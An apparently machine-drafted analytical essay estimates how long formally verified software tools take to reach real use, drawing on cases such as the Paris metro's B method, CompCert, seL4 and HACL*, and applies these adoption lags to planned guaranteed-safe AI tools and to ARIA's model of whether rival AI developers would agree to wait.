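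Boeing's 737 MAX is an extreme case of how long a corrected product can wait for approval. Boeing first applied for approval of the aircraft in January 2012 and got it in March 2017. Two years later the FAA grounded the aircraft after two crashes in which flight-control software, acting on a faulty sensor reading, had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing announced in May 2019 that it had finished the corrected software, but further problems emerged, and the FAA didn't clear the aircraft to fly until November 2020, 18 months after Boeing's announcement. A proof that the original software met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes, because the requirements themselves were unsafe.

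### A range for each step

The ranges below are based on a few cases, and the figures for tools and products are the least well supported. Few tools need every step, and steps can overlap, so adding up the column would overstate the lag for most tools.

| Step | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a law | 1 to 3½ years | California passed SB 53 within one year, after an earlier bill had failed; the AI Act took from April 2021 to July 2024 |
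| Bring its duties into force | 3 months to 4 years | SB 53 at the short end; the AI Act's rules for AI inside regulated products at the long end |
| Write a technical standard | 3½ to 8 years | First AI Act standard, 3 years 5 months; DO-178C, about 5½ years; ED-324, at least 7 |
| Get a regulator to recognise it | 1 to 2 years | The FAA took 19 months over DO-178C |
| Qualify a proof tool | 1 to 3 years | NASA's trial runs took about two years, without an authority to satisfy |
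| Certify a product | 1 to 5 years | The 737 MAX took just over 5 years, including much of its development; the lower figure is a guess for a single piece of low-risk software |
| Approve an update | A few weeks to 2 years | The corrected 737 MAX waited 18 months after Boeing announced the fix; the lower figure is a guess for a small change with a clear impact analysis |

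## How long purchase and installation take

Once a certificate permits a company to use a tool, the company still has to find the money, choose a supplier, fit the tool to equipment that may be decades old, and train people to use it. Some of these steps follow schedules that a better product cannot change.

### From approval to daily use

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, sets spending limits for local electricity network companies five years at a time. The current period runs from April 2023 to March 2028, and the companies submitted their plans in December 2021. A grid controller approved in 2022 came too late to be included in those plans. A company can move money between projects or apply to an innovation fund, but these funds pay for trials more readily than for full installation.

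The utility then puts the contract out to tender. EU law gives bidders at least 35 days in an open competition, but engineers spend months writing the requirements and comparing bids. The requirements are a particular problem for verified tools. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, wanted its signalling suppliers to prove their software with a technique called the B method. In the early 2000s only Alstom and Siemens used it, and European competition rules did not let RATP demand it. According to *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016), the tenders had to accept any other method with "an equivalent proving capacity". Some suppliers then offered methods that produced no proofs. A grid company that insisted on a proof certificate while only one firm sold them would probably run into the same rules.

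The winning product then goes into a pilot, which can take a year if it has to include a winter. The pilot may overlap with certification if the regulator accepts its data.

Fitting the tool to old equipment can take much longer. Paris metro line 1 opened in 1900, and RATP began converting it to driverless running in 2007. The train-control software was the same type as on line 14, which had carried passengers since 1998, but RATP also needed new trains and platform-edge doors and had to keep the line open throughout. The French firm CLEARSY, which checked the safety software, describes a phase in which automatic trains and trains with drivers shared the track. The first driverless trains carried passengers in November 2011, and the last trains with drivers left in December 2012. The plan quoted in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* was to start driverless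 service early in 2011 and finish the conversion in 2012, so the project took more than five years even though it ran nearly to schedule.

A grid gatekeeper would give only partial protection during such a changeover, so the adoption lag runs to the end of it.

Control-room staff also need training, especially in what to do when the gatekeeper rejects a schedule and hands control to the backup. The company also needs a few people who understand the proofs. Bonvoisin, who headed RATP's railway safety division, wrote that it was rather difficult to find people skilled in formal methods until the middle of the 2000s. University courses and specialist firms then met the need, more than ten years after RATP had started to rely on people with these skills.

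Upkeep continues for as long as the software is in use. RATP's *Ligne 14 Heritage* lists five extensions of line 14, and each one changes the track description that the software depends on. For its early systems, RATP wrote a separate program to check each project's data, and these programs became very hard to maintain. In 2009 it redesigned one tool, OVADO, to work on any line, and later used it for lines 1, 3, 5 and 9. The makers of grid gatekeepers could likewise use one verified program for all networks and a separate, checkable description of each.

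RATP's figures suggest that proofs save money mainly during upkeep. The first time its engineers proved properties of a supplier's finished software, the work cost as much as conventional checking, because they had to adapt their tools to the supplier's way of working. Rerunning the proofs after the supplier changed the software cost much less. Replacing validation tests with proofs cut the total checking workload by about a quarter.

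### A buyer that paid for its own proof tools

RATP turned to formal methods in the late 1980s, while it was installing SACEM, its first software-based train control, on the busy suburban line A. After the planned tests had finished, track trials revealed unsafe behaviour, so RATP asked a group of software experts to model the code mathematically. According to Bonvoisin's slides, they found and corrected about 20 unsafe scenarios before passengers used the system in 1989. One of the experts was Jean-Raymond Abrial, the inventor of the B method.

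An engineer who uses B first writes an abstract model of the software and states what must always hold, for example that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. The engineer then adds detail to the model in steps, proving at each step that the new version conforms to the one before. When the model is detailed enough, a program translates it into ordinary code.

RATP paid for an industrial toolkit for the method in 1993, and in 1995 it required the supplier of line 14's train-protection software to use it. The line opened in 1998, and Bonvoisin wrote 18 years later that the software had never needed a modification. CLEARSY, which sells the toolkit, reports in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) that the software was still in service after that year's extension.

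The proofs took up little of those five years. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on an engineers' mailing list, reports that the software for line 14 came to 86,000 lines and had 27,800 statements to prove. The tools proved all but 8.1 per cent automatically, and people needed 7.1 months of labour for the rest. For the shuttle at Roissy airport, finished in 2006, the software was nearly twice as long, yet the manual share fell to 3.3 per cent and the labour to 4.6 months. These figures leave out the time spent writing the models. Even so, faster proving could hardly have brought the opening of line 14 forward, because RATP also had to build the railway.

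B spread from there one line at a time, to New York's Canarsie line, the Roissy shuttle and others. *Formal Methods in Industry*, by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, reports that by 2024 about 100 metro lines had an Alstom train-control system that engineers had analysed at the design stage using B. A metro buys new signalling only every few decades, so even a successful product has to wait for each city's next purchase.

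RATP was not much quicker with its next proved product. At the end of the 2000s it started research on proving the safety of signalling built from relays (electrical switches). It expected to put the first new equipment, checked in the traditional way, into service at the end of 2016, and the first equipment checked with the full proof process by 2019. That is about ten years from the start of research to the planned use of the full process, even though RATP already had the tools and staff and wanted to use them.

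### A compiler and an operating system without a sponsor like RATP

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a machine, and a faulty one can introduce errors into a correct program. Xavier Leroy's group at the French research institute INRIA built CompCert, a C compiler, and proved that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Leroy published the proof for the main part in 2006, and by 2009 the group had a compiler for most of the C that engineers use in critical equipment.

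Independent evidence that the proof was worth having came in 2011, when computer scientists at the University of Utah reported testing eleven C compilers on random programs and finding errors in every one. Even after about six years of processor time, the only errors they had found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not yet cover.

Yet the first commercial licences came only in 2015, when the German firm AbsInt began to sell and support the compiler. In 2018, nine years after the compiler was largely complete, AbsInt, Leroy and the engine maker MTU described its use in a control system for emergency diesel generators at nuclear plants. They had used the proof as part of the case for certification.

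Part of the delay came from the lack of a commercial supplier, since a company that maintains a control system for decades will not build it on a research group's software. Engineers who switch compilers also have to repeat timing measurements and tests on the new machine code and qualify the compiler for their standard. The machine code CompCert produced also ran about a tenth slower than that of the free compiler GCC at its usual setting. Most programmers can tolerate rare compiler errors, so they had little reason to switch, and most still use GCC or its main rival, LLVM.

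The seL4 microkernel has had a similar history, with more public funding. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. In 2009, a team at the Australian research centre NICTA proved that the 8,700 lines of C in seL4 did exactly what the specification required, which took about 20 person-years. The code remained proprietary until July 2014, which limited outside use for five years.

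DARPA, the American defence research agency, gave seL4 a first serious trial in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which began in 2012. Boeing's engineers fitted seL4 to the mission computer of the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They first ran the existing software as a whole, without rewriting it, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. They then moved the less trusted pieces, such as the camera software, into separate compartments. In the summer of 2015 DARPA gave a team of professional hackers six weeks and direct access to one compartment, but the hackers failed to break out. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a route near Mesa, Arizona, while hostile software attacked the mission computer through the camera system and an infected USB stick. The attacks disabled some subsystems but did not affect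 the safety of the flight.

The helicopter is good evidence that engineers can retrofit a verified component to an old system, but weaker evidence about adoption, because DARPA paid for the work and nobody had to run the aircraft as a business afterwards.

The proof also covered less than many buyers needed. It applied to one configuration on one family of processors, and extending it took years. Proofcraft (2026), the company that now does much of this work, finished two long-awaited extensions in 2026. In June it proved the correctness of the version for *mixed-criticality* systems, in which urgent and less important programs share a processor, as they do in cars. That proof holds for RISC-V processors, but the company has not yet extended it to 64-bit Arm, the family used in most phones. In August it completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm by showing that the kernel stops a program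 from learning information without authorisation. The correctness proof for that family dates from 2024, and the proof that programs cannot alter each other's data without permission from 2025.

Until June 2026, the security proofs also required a device's maker to fix permanently how much processor time each compartment received. Proofcraft admits that this rule made the protection hard to use, and has now proved a more flexible version. Work on running seL4 across several processor cores was still under way in April. Customers who decided that the 2009 proof did not fit their product may have been right, and customers could also be right to decide that the first gatekeepers do not fit theirs.

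### A library that reached users within months

HACL* is a library of cryptographic routines, the code that browsers use to keep connections private. Researchers at INRIA and Microsoft wrote it in a language designed for proofs and translated it automatically into C. They proved that the routines compute the right result, stay within their own memory and do not leak secrets through their running time. Their paper circulated in June 2017. Mozilla included one of the routines in version 57 of its Firefox browser, released that November.

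Firefox began using the code five months after publication, and automatic updates carried it to most users within weeks. Hundreds of millions of people used the browser, but only Mozilla had to decide to adopt the code. Its engineers had worked with the researchers beforehand. The new routine had the same inputs and outputs as the old one, took up little code and ran faster, so nothing else in the browser had to change. By 2018 Google had added a different set of proved routines, from MIT, to Chrome.

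The same library took longer to enter the programming language Python. Jonathan Protzenko, one of the library's developers, proposed in November 2022 that Python use it for hashing, which reduces a file to a short fingerprint. He announced in April 2025 that the replacement was complete. Volunteers maintain Python for a wide range of computers, and the new code had to build on all of them.

| System | Proof | First real use | Wide use | What caused the wait |
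|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 14 train protection (B method) | 1995 to 1998, as the supplier wrote the software | 1998 | From the 2000s, one metro line at a time | Building the line; then each city's renewal cycle, tender rules and a shortage of skilled staff |
| CompCert | 2006 for the main part; largely complete in 2009 | Commercial licences in 2015; use in nuclear plants' backup generators described in 2018 | Not reached | No commercial supplier at first; requalification; few programmers felt the need |
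| seL4 | 2009; correctness for mixed-criticality systems and full security proofs on 64-bit Arm in 2026 | Helicopter tests from 2015 to 2017 | Not reached in ordinary computers and phones | Closed code until 2014; products rebuilt around it; proofs missing for many processors and configurations |
| HACL* | 2017 | November 2017, in Firefox | Within weeks, through Firefox updates | Almost no wait in Firefox; two and a half years for hashing in Python |

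### What practitioners say, and the attempts nobody records

Ter Beek and colleagues report a survey that asked 130 experts in formal methods what limits the use of these methods in industry. The most common answer, from 71.5 per cent, was that engineers lack training. The next two, each from 66.9 per cent, were that academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance, and that the methods do not fit into the way industry designs products. A further 63.8 per cent cited a steep learning curve, and 62.3 per cent cited developers' reluctance to change how they work.

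These barriers match the cases well. AbsInt's support mattered to CompCert because of the second barrier, and Mozilla avoided most of the others because its programmers received ordinary C code. AI that writes proofs would help mainly with the learning curve, and less with the design process or the need for a supplier who provides support.

The survey also asked whether formal methods pay for themselves. Only 15 per cent of the experts thought they do so immediately, while 58.5 per cent expected a profit in the medium and long term and 12.3 per cent only in the long term. A company with annual budgets finds it hard to approve such an investment even if it believes the forecast. There is also little evidence behind these opinions, as Ter Beek and colleagues know of only one study, on railways, that gives the costs and benefits of formal methods in money.

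The people who answered were mostly researchers who had built careers on the subject, including three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. A purchasing manager who had turned down a verified product might have named price first. The published cases have a similar slant, because companies seldom write papers about tools they tried and dropped. A review of formal methods in railways covered 328 papers, of which 79 involved industry.

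Suppose that successful tools take a median of eight years to reach wide use, but that half of all attempts never get there. Only about a quarter of all attempts then reach wide use within eight years, so the median for all attempts is longer than eight years. Planning with the dates in the table therefore assumes success. The record for AI components is shorter still. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, found 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and listed limited real-world validation among the persistent gaps.

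### Two public wagers on guaranteed-safe AI

Wagers set their terms in advance, so failed predictions are on record. On Manifold, a site where people trade forecasts mostly for play money, a user asked *Will a gatekeeper be deployed in the real world by EoY 2025?*. The terms required a reasonably public company to use a gatekeeper for quality assurance "in an actual industry with actual customers". The gatekeeper's makers also had to refer to ARIA's programme or acknowledge the influence of Dalrymple's ideas. The AI behind it did not have to be advanced, and when a trader pointed out that even simple industrial automation might qualify, the organiser agreed.

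An early copy of the market shows a price implying a 66 per cent chance, which later fell to 15 per cent. Another market, Manifold's *Will a gatekeeper proof of concept be at least informally published*, covered any proof of concept by the middle of 2025, even on toy problems. It stood at 1 per cent a few hours after trading closed. These are prices, not official rulings, and no more than ten people traded in either market. But the direction is clear, and it fits events at ARIA, where the programme still had money to allocate to applications in May 2026, five months after the deployment deadline.

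By then the programme had also changed its goal. The original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In the thesis, Ammann calls timely international agreement less likely than before and turns to strengthening society's defences, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann expects the most consequential applications to come from other organisations after the programme ends in late 2027.

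Hatfield-Dodds, who had called formal verification overrated, made the other wager. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, had listed projects that could demonstrate the approach, including a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds thought that nobody would try, or that the attempt would fail. He staked 10,000 dollars against Ben Goldhaber's 1,000 on these terms:

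- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design, if the proof does not rule out mechanical picking, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three matching locks.
- If the locks exist, Goldhaber wins provided that experts have made credible attempts to pick one by the end of 2027 and all have failed. A successful attempt wins the bet for Hatfield-Dodds.
- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or nobody credible tried to pick them, each man gives half his stake to charity.
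- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and would-be pickers may study it beforehand.

The first test falls on 31 December 2026, so the bet is still open. Goldhaber has since put his chances below 10 per cent, because he had expected at least one relevant physical project to begin within six months and none had. At those stakes he needed a chance of about 9 per cent to break even. If he loses because nobody built a lock, the result will be weak evidence about whether such a proof is possible. It will be stronger evidence about adoption, since a project with a clear goal and willing judges would have failed to find a builder.

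### Replacing the world's encryption

Few verified tools exist, so the best evidence on mass adoption comes from outside the field. A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that now protect most connections and digital signatures, so NIST, the US standards agency, asked for replacements in 2016. It published the first three standards in August 2024.

Governments allow about a decade for the rest. A NIST draft of November 2024 would discourage the most common strength of the old methods after 2030 and forbid the old methods altogether after 2035. In March 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set target dates for organisations of 2028 for finding everything that needs changing, 2031 for moving their most important systems and 2035 for finishing. The EU chose the end of 2030 as its date for high-risk uses. Some companies have chosen earlier dates for their own systems.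 Google announced in March 2026 that it was aiming for 2029.

Planners in this field already work backwards from the danger. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is to worry if

$$x + y > z,$$

where $x$ is the number of years for which data must stay secret, $y$ the number of years the changeover takes and $z$ the number of years until a suitable quantum computer exists. The term $x$ appears because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The rest is the same comparison between an adoption lag and a deadline event.

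One part of the changeover has gone quickly: the step in which a browser and a website agree on a secret key. Google turned on a quantum-resistant method for this step by default in desktop Chrome in April 2024, before the standard was final. Eighteen months later, in October 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, reported that more than half of its traffic from human visitors used such a method. A few browser makers and a few large network operators made this change, and they could move separately because a browser that meets an older server falls back to the old method.

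The switch to new digital signatures, which prove that a website or a software update is genuine, has hardly started. Certificate issuers, browser makers and server owners all have to change their systems, and many devices have the old keys built into their hardware. The new signatures are also bigger. One standard type takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common signature today. Nobody gains much by switching first, because a site has to keep its old certificate until nearly all its visitors' browsers can read the new kind.

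### A free and urgent fix

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used AI models, The Next Web reported. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, though nobody had reported mass attacks.

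A software fix is among the easiest things to adopt. It is free, replaces a product the user already has, and in most companies needs no tender or new approval. Wide publicity also helped in this case, as did hosting companies, which can update many customers' sites at once.

Even so, fixes spread slowly on average. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches examined software flaws that the American government lists as already exploited by attackers. Organisations took about 55 days after a fix came out to repair half of them, and about 8 per cent remained open after a year. Attackers began scanning the internet for such a flaw after a median of five days.

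The slowest repairs take much longer than the median suggests. If organisations repaired the open flaws at one steady rate, halving the number every 55 days, only about 1 per cent would remain after a year. Verizon's figure is about 8 per cent, so some organisations are slower for reasons other than chance. Some do not know that they have the software, and others run equipment that they cannot stop or whose supplier has gone out of business. If DNA sellers adopted a gatekeeper at the speed of these repairs, 92 per cent would have it after a year, but a buyer who tried 20 sellers at random would still have an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one without it.

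### Counting the decisions

HACL* and seL4 are both proved code, and the proof of seL4 was already eight years old when Mozilla adopted HACL* in Firefox. The biggest difference is how many organisations have to agree to use it. Hundreds of millions of people received HACL* after one decision by Mozilla, while every maker of a car, phone or aircraft has to decide on seL4 for itself and then redesign a product.

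A simple model shows how the number of decisions lengthens the wait. Suppose that $n$ organisations each decide independently at a constant rate and take $m$ years on average. The expected time until the last one has adopted is

$$m\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

If organisations adopt independently and each takes two years on average, it takes nearly six years on average for all of a group of ten to adopt, and more than ten years for all of a group of a hundred. The patching figures suggest that real stragglers are slower than this. But organisations do not really decide independently. A legal deadline, a frightening attack or a supplier changing the default setting can lead many of them to adopt at about the same time, and the supplier's choice may replace a thousand decisions with one.

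Delays add up differently when decisions depend on each other. A hospital cannot install a verified firewall until its equipment supplier supports it, and the supplier may wait until enough hospitals ask. With web signatures, each group has a reason to let another move first. RATP avoided this problem by paying for the toolkit and then requiring its supplier to use it.

Adoption time depends on working conditions as well as the number of decisions. Line 1 had one owner but took five years, because the work was physical and the trains had to keep running. Mozilla could ship HACL* quickly partly because the old code was easy to restore. A grid operator, like Mozilla, has one decision to make, but its working conditions are closer to those on Line 1.

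The ranges below cover the time from having an approved product to enough users having installed it. They are judgements based on these few cases, nearly all successes, so the true waits are more likely to be longer than shorter.

| Tool | Separate decisions needed | Closest precedents | Purchase and installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper for AI research agents | One in each frontier laboratory | HACL* in Firefox, though a gatekeeper would touch far more of the company's work | 6 months to 2 years |
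| Grid controller | One, by the operator | Paris line 1 | 2 to 7 years |
| Verified firewall | Thousands, or far fewer if cloud companies and software suppliers install it for their customers | Patching at the fast end, quantum-resistant encryption at the slow end | 2 to 10 years |
| DNA-synthesis gatekeeper | One by every seller and every maker of synthesis machines, worldwide | Quantum-resistant signatures, but without an official finishing date | 5 years or more; perhaps never without legal compulsion |

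## Calculating the latest date by which a tool must be finished

Cryptographers have been doing this kind of calculation for more than a decade, using Michele Mosca's rule that an organisation should worry if $x + y > z$. When Mosca (2015) set out the problem in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, he could point to workable replacements, but he worried about the time needed to move to them.

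Two of his terms carry over to AI tools unchanged. The changeover time $y$ is the adoption lag $L$, and $z$, which for Mosca ends when a quantum computer can break the code, is the time left until the deadline event. But the rule has no term for research, because the cryptographers already had candidates to switch to. Most guaranteed-safe tools don't exist yet, so the planner has to add the years $r$ until the tool is technically finished. If $e$ is the number of years from today to the deadline event, the tool will be late when

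$$r + L > e.$$

The term $x$, the years for which data must stay secret, is zero for the grid controller, because an attacker can't store up a blackout the way a spy can store encrypted messages to read later. It is slightly above zero for the firewall, because an intruder who copies a hospital's network plans today can give them to a more capable model in three years, if the plans are still accurate. The schedules below leave $x$ out, which makes the firewall's dates slightly too late.

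Nobody knows $z$ either. For *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani (2025) surveyed 26 experts, who put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28 to 49 per cent within ten years and 51 to 70 per cent within fifteen. On these estimates, an organisation that needs ten years for the changeover and must keep its data secret for another five is more likely than not to be too late.

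The estimate can also move suddenly. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda (2026) describes changing his planning date from 2035 to 2029 after two papers sharply cut the estimated size of the quantum computer required. He had been drafting an article advising engineers to take their time and redesign their protocols around the larger new signatures. Because the changeover would still take as long, he gave up the redesign and now tells them to ship what they have.

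Valsorda also thinks the useful question for planning is whether anyone can be sure that the machine will *not* exist by 2030, because users want much better than even odds of being safe. By the same reasoning, a planner guarding against irreversible harm should work from an early estimate of when the event will happen, not the middle one.

### Two worked schedules

In a November 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as his leading candidate for showing that the programme's tools are useful. The firewall would protect the connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control once ran over dedicated wires and now run over the internet. He favoured information technology partly because it gives faster feedback, and he wanted an effect sooner than he had originally planned.

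The table lists what has to happen after such a firewall, or a grid controller, is technically finished. The durations, in years, are illustrative. They draw on the ranges given earlier for approval and installation, but most of the middle values are guesses, as are the durations of steps that have no good precedent.

| Step | Short | Middle | Long | When it can start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Firewall:* turn the demonstration into a supported product | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | At once |
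| *Firewall:* get the certificate that cautious customers want | 0 | 1 | 3 | At once |
| *Firewall:* purchase and installation by nearly all critical operators | 2 | 5 | 10 | After both steps above |
| *Grid:* agree with the regulator what evidence counts | 1 | 4 | 8 | At once |
| *Grid:* qualify the proof tools | 1 | 2 | 3 | After the regulator agrees the evidence |
| *Grid:* build and test the world model of the network | 1 | 2 | 3 | At once |
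| *Grid:* certify the controller | 1 | 2 | 5 | After all three steps above |
| *Grid:* purchase and installation by one operator | 2 | 4 | 7 | After certification |

The adoption lag is the time taken by the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. For the firewall, the first two steps overlap, so the middle estimate is 1 + 5 = 6 years rather than 7. The low estimate is 2.5 years and the high estimate is 13.

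The middle estimate for the grid controller's chain is 4 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 12 years, and the estimates range from 5 to 23. The world model isn't on this chain, so the engineers could start building it four years late without delaying anything, and hiring more of them wouldn't bring the controller into use any sooner. Persuading the regulator to accept data from a pilot might help, because a year of installation could then overlap with certification.

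For the firewall, the deadline event is attackers gaining free use of a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws. The early, middle and late dates for this event are November 2026, April 2027 and July 2029.

The calculation for the grid controller needs one more step, because its deadline is the day an operator connects an *unverified* AI to the switches. That day comes after a suitable AI exists, since the operator must first buy and install it. The schedule uses the dates for general AI (the end of 2027, mid-2030 and mid-2045) as a stand-in for when a suitable AI will exist. These dates are probably too late, because a narrower system could run a grid earlier. Installing the unverified product takes about as long as installing the verified one, so the two installation times cancel, leaving only the difference in approval time.

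The size of that difference depends on the regulator. If the unverified rival needs no approval, the verified controller is behind by the whole approval chain, which takes 3, 8 or 16 years. If the rival has to wait for the same rules and certificate, the verified controller is behind only by the time it takes to qualify the proof tools, which is 1, 2 or 3 years.

| Tool and date used | Latest finish, short lag | Latest finish, middle lag | Latest finish, long lag |
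|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall, early (November 2026) | May 2024 | November 2020 | November 2013 |
| Firewall, middle (April 2027) | October 2024 | April 2021 | April 2014 |
| Firewall, late (July 2029) | January 2027 | July 2023 | July 2016 |
| Grid, rival needs no approval, early (end of 2027) | End of 2024 | End of 2019 | End of 2011 |
| Grid, rival needs no approval, middle (July 2030) | July 2027 | July 2022 | July 2014 |
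| Grid, rival needs no approval, late (July 2045) | July 2042 | July 2037 | July 2029 |
| Grid, rival needs approval, early (end of 2027) | End of 2026 | End of 2025 | End of 2024 |
| Grid, rival needs approval, middle (July 2030) | July 2029 | July 2028 | July 2027 |
| Grid, rival needs approval, late (July 2045) | July 2044 | July 2043 | July 2042 |

Eight of the nine possible deadlines for finishing the firewall have passed, and the ninth is next month. Unless somebody finishes a firewall almost immediately and customers then install it unusually fast, attackers will have the ability before customers have the firewall.

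The grid controller's dates are spread over more than thirty years. The middle estimate was July 2022 if the rival needs no approval and is July 2028 if it does. These dates also depend heavily on the forecast. Wiblin, who interviewed the philosopher Toby Ord, reports that Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. Ord's milestone is more demanding than a machine that can balance supply and demand, but using his date would move the middle estimate without approval from 2022 to 2030.

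### The chance of being in time

A table of nine dates doesn't say how likely each combination is. To find that out, let $S(t)$ be the chance that the deadline event has not yet happened by date $t$. If the adoption lag takes the value $L_i$ with probability $w_i$, a tool finished at $R$ is in time with probability

$$P(R + L \le E) = \sum_i w_i \, S(R + L_i).$$

A common shortcut replaces a smooth distribution with its low, middle and high values, weighted 30, 40 and 30 per cent. $S$, the chance that the event is still to come, is 90 per cent at the early date, 50 per cent at the middle date and 10 per cent at the late date. Between consecutive dates, and after the last, $S$ is assumed to fall by a constant proportion each year.

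A firewall finished in January 2028, just after ARIA's programme ends, would be in wide use by July 2030 with the short lag, when the chance that attackers still lack the ability is about 4.9 per cent. With the middle lag it would be in wide use by January 2034, when the chance is 0.4 per cent, and with the long lag the chance is practically zero. The weighted chance that the firewall is in wide use before attackers gain the ability is therefore 0.3 × 4.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or about 1.6 per cent. The same calculation for the grid uses only the difference in approval times, as before.

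| Tool finished in | Firewall | Grid controller, rival needs no approval | Grid controller, rival needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 3% | 33% | 72% |
| January 2028 | 2% | 29% | 58% |
| January 2030 | Under 1% | 23% | 43% |

For the grid, making the rival wait for approval helps more than finishing the controller three years earlier. A controller finished in 2030 has a 43 per cent chance if the rival must wait, compared with 33 per cent for one finished next month if the rival need not.

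The percentages are rough. The steps in a long chain are unlikely to all run short or all run long, so the short and long totals are less likely than their weights imply. The error is smaller when one cause, such as an impatient regulator, speeds up all the steps. "In time" here means before the event. For the firewall, the event is the day attackers get the ability, not the day they use it against a particular hospital.

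### Why fast AI progress makes the lag matter more

The research date and the deadline tend to move together, because better AI both finds proofs and causes the danger. Ammann writes that when ARIA dropped its competition for specialised proof-writing AI, it moved the £18 million to building proof tools. She expects AI to cut the cost of proofs for large systems, which has always been the method's weak point. The same improvement in AI also lets criminals use a capable model sooner.

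The adoption lag hardly moves, because budget periods and winter trials take as long as they did before.

Suppose that the danger is 14 years away, research needs 4 more years, and adoption takes 6. The tool is ready for use in year 10, with 4 years to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed, the danger is 7 years away and research takes 2, so the tool comes into use in year 8, a year late. In general, if progress runs $k$ times faster, the tool is in time only if

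$$\frac{e - r}{k} \ge L.$$

At the original speed of progress, adoption takes up 43 per cent of the time before the danger arrives, and at double speed it takes up 86 per cent. Above about 2.3 times the original speed, the danger arrives in less than the six years adoption takes, so the tool is late even if the research is already complete, and faster proofs can't help.

A planner who treats the date research ends and the date the danger arrives as independent will overestimate the chance of success. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the fast one, research ends in 2027 and the danger arrives in 2028. In the slow one, the dates are 2031 and 2036. With a six-year lag, the tool is late in both worlds. But pairing the dates at random adds a case in which research ends in 2027 and the danger arrives in 2036, which gives a 25 per cent chance of being in time. The table of percentages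 above has a milder version of this error. If a team finishes in January 2028 because AI progress is rapid, the deadline dates in that row should be earlier too.

### How long rivals would wait

Developers could push the deadline back by agreeing to hold off. Appendix B of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) models how long such an agreement can last before a developer would benefit from breaking it.

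Two developers race to build AI, and each chooses between a safe design and mainstream AI. Mainstream AI causes an accident with probability 50 per cent, against 0.6 per cent for the safe design, and an accident is worth 0 to both developers. If a developer wins with mainstream AI and there is no accident, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.1. A developer who wins with the safe design shares the benefits, so the loser gets 99 per cent of what the winner gets. If both choose the same design, each has an even chance of winning. If only one chooses the safe design, that developer wins 5 per cent of the time.

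The safe design has a cost. For the first $T$ years, the developers earn only a fraction $a_0$ of what mainstream AI would have brought in. After that the acute risk period is over and they earn the full amount. With future income discounted at 5.33 per cent a year, which was the main American interest rate at the time, the safe route is worth a fraction

$$\alpha = a_0\,(1 - g^T) + g^T, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1.0533}$$

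of the mainstream one. The term $g^T$ is the share of total value that comes after year $T$. When $T$ is 10 years, that share is 59 per cent, and with $a_0$ at 16.9 per cent, $\alpha$ is about 0.66.

With these numbers, each developer expects 0.66 if both keep the agreement and wait, and 0.51 if it races while the other waits, so neither gains by breaking the agreement. If both race, each expects 0.28. A developer that waits while the other races expects 0.08.

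The longest tolerable wait follows from the published parameters. When both wait, each developer expects $0.989\alpha$, which is slightly below $\alpha$ because of the small accident risk and the loser's 1 per cent penalty. A developer that breaks the agreement wins 95 per cent of the time and avoids an accident half the time, which is worth 0.475. The remaining 5 per cent, when the safe rival wins after all, adds about $0.049\alpha$. The two choices are equal when

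$$0.989\,\alpha = 0.475 + 0.049\,\alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha \approx 0.505.$$

Solving for the time gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\ln 1.0533}\,\ln\frac{1 - a_0}{0.505 - a_0},$$

which is about 17 years if the safe route earns 16.9 per cent of mainstream income in the meantime and about 14 years if it earns 5 per cent. Dalrymple states the condition for agreement more simply, as less than 15 years and more than 5 per cent. The two roughly match, although at the corner his condition is a little generous. A wait of exactly 15 years would need about 8.6 per cent.

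While the safe route earns only a small fraction of mainstream income, the accident probability matters far more than the exact fraction. Dalrymple chose 50 per cent because it is the least committal figure for two outcomes by the mathematical criterion he uses. It expresses ignorance and isn't an estimate. The break-even for other values is:

| Chance that mainstream AI causes an accident | Longest wait, safe route earns 5% | Longest wait, safe route earns 16.9% |
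|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 30% | 7.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 14.2 years | 17.4 years |
| 70% | 25.5 years | 35.1 years |

A developer that thinks the danger is 10 per cent won't wait much longer than two years at either income. The limit would be only about 3.8 years if the safe route earned half of mainstream income, but about 11.6 years if it earned 80 per cent. Evidence that raised the developer's estimate of the danger from 10 to 30 per cent would therefore lengthen the wait more than tripling the safe route's income from 16.9 per cent of mainstream income would.

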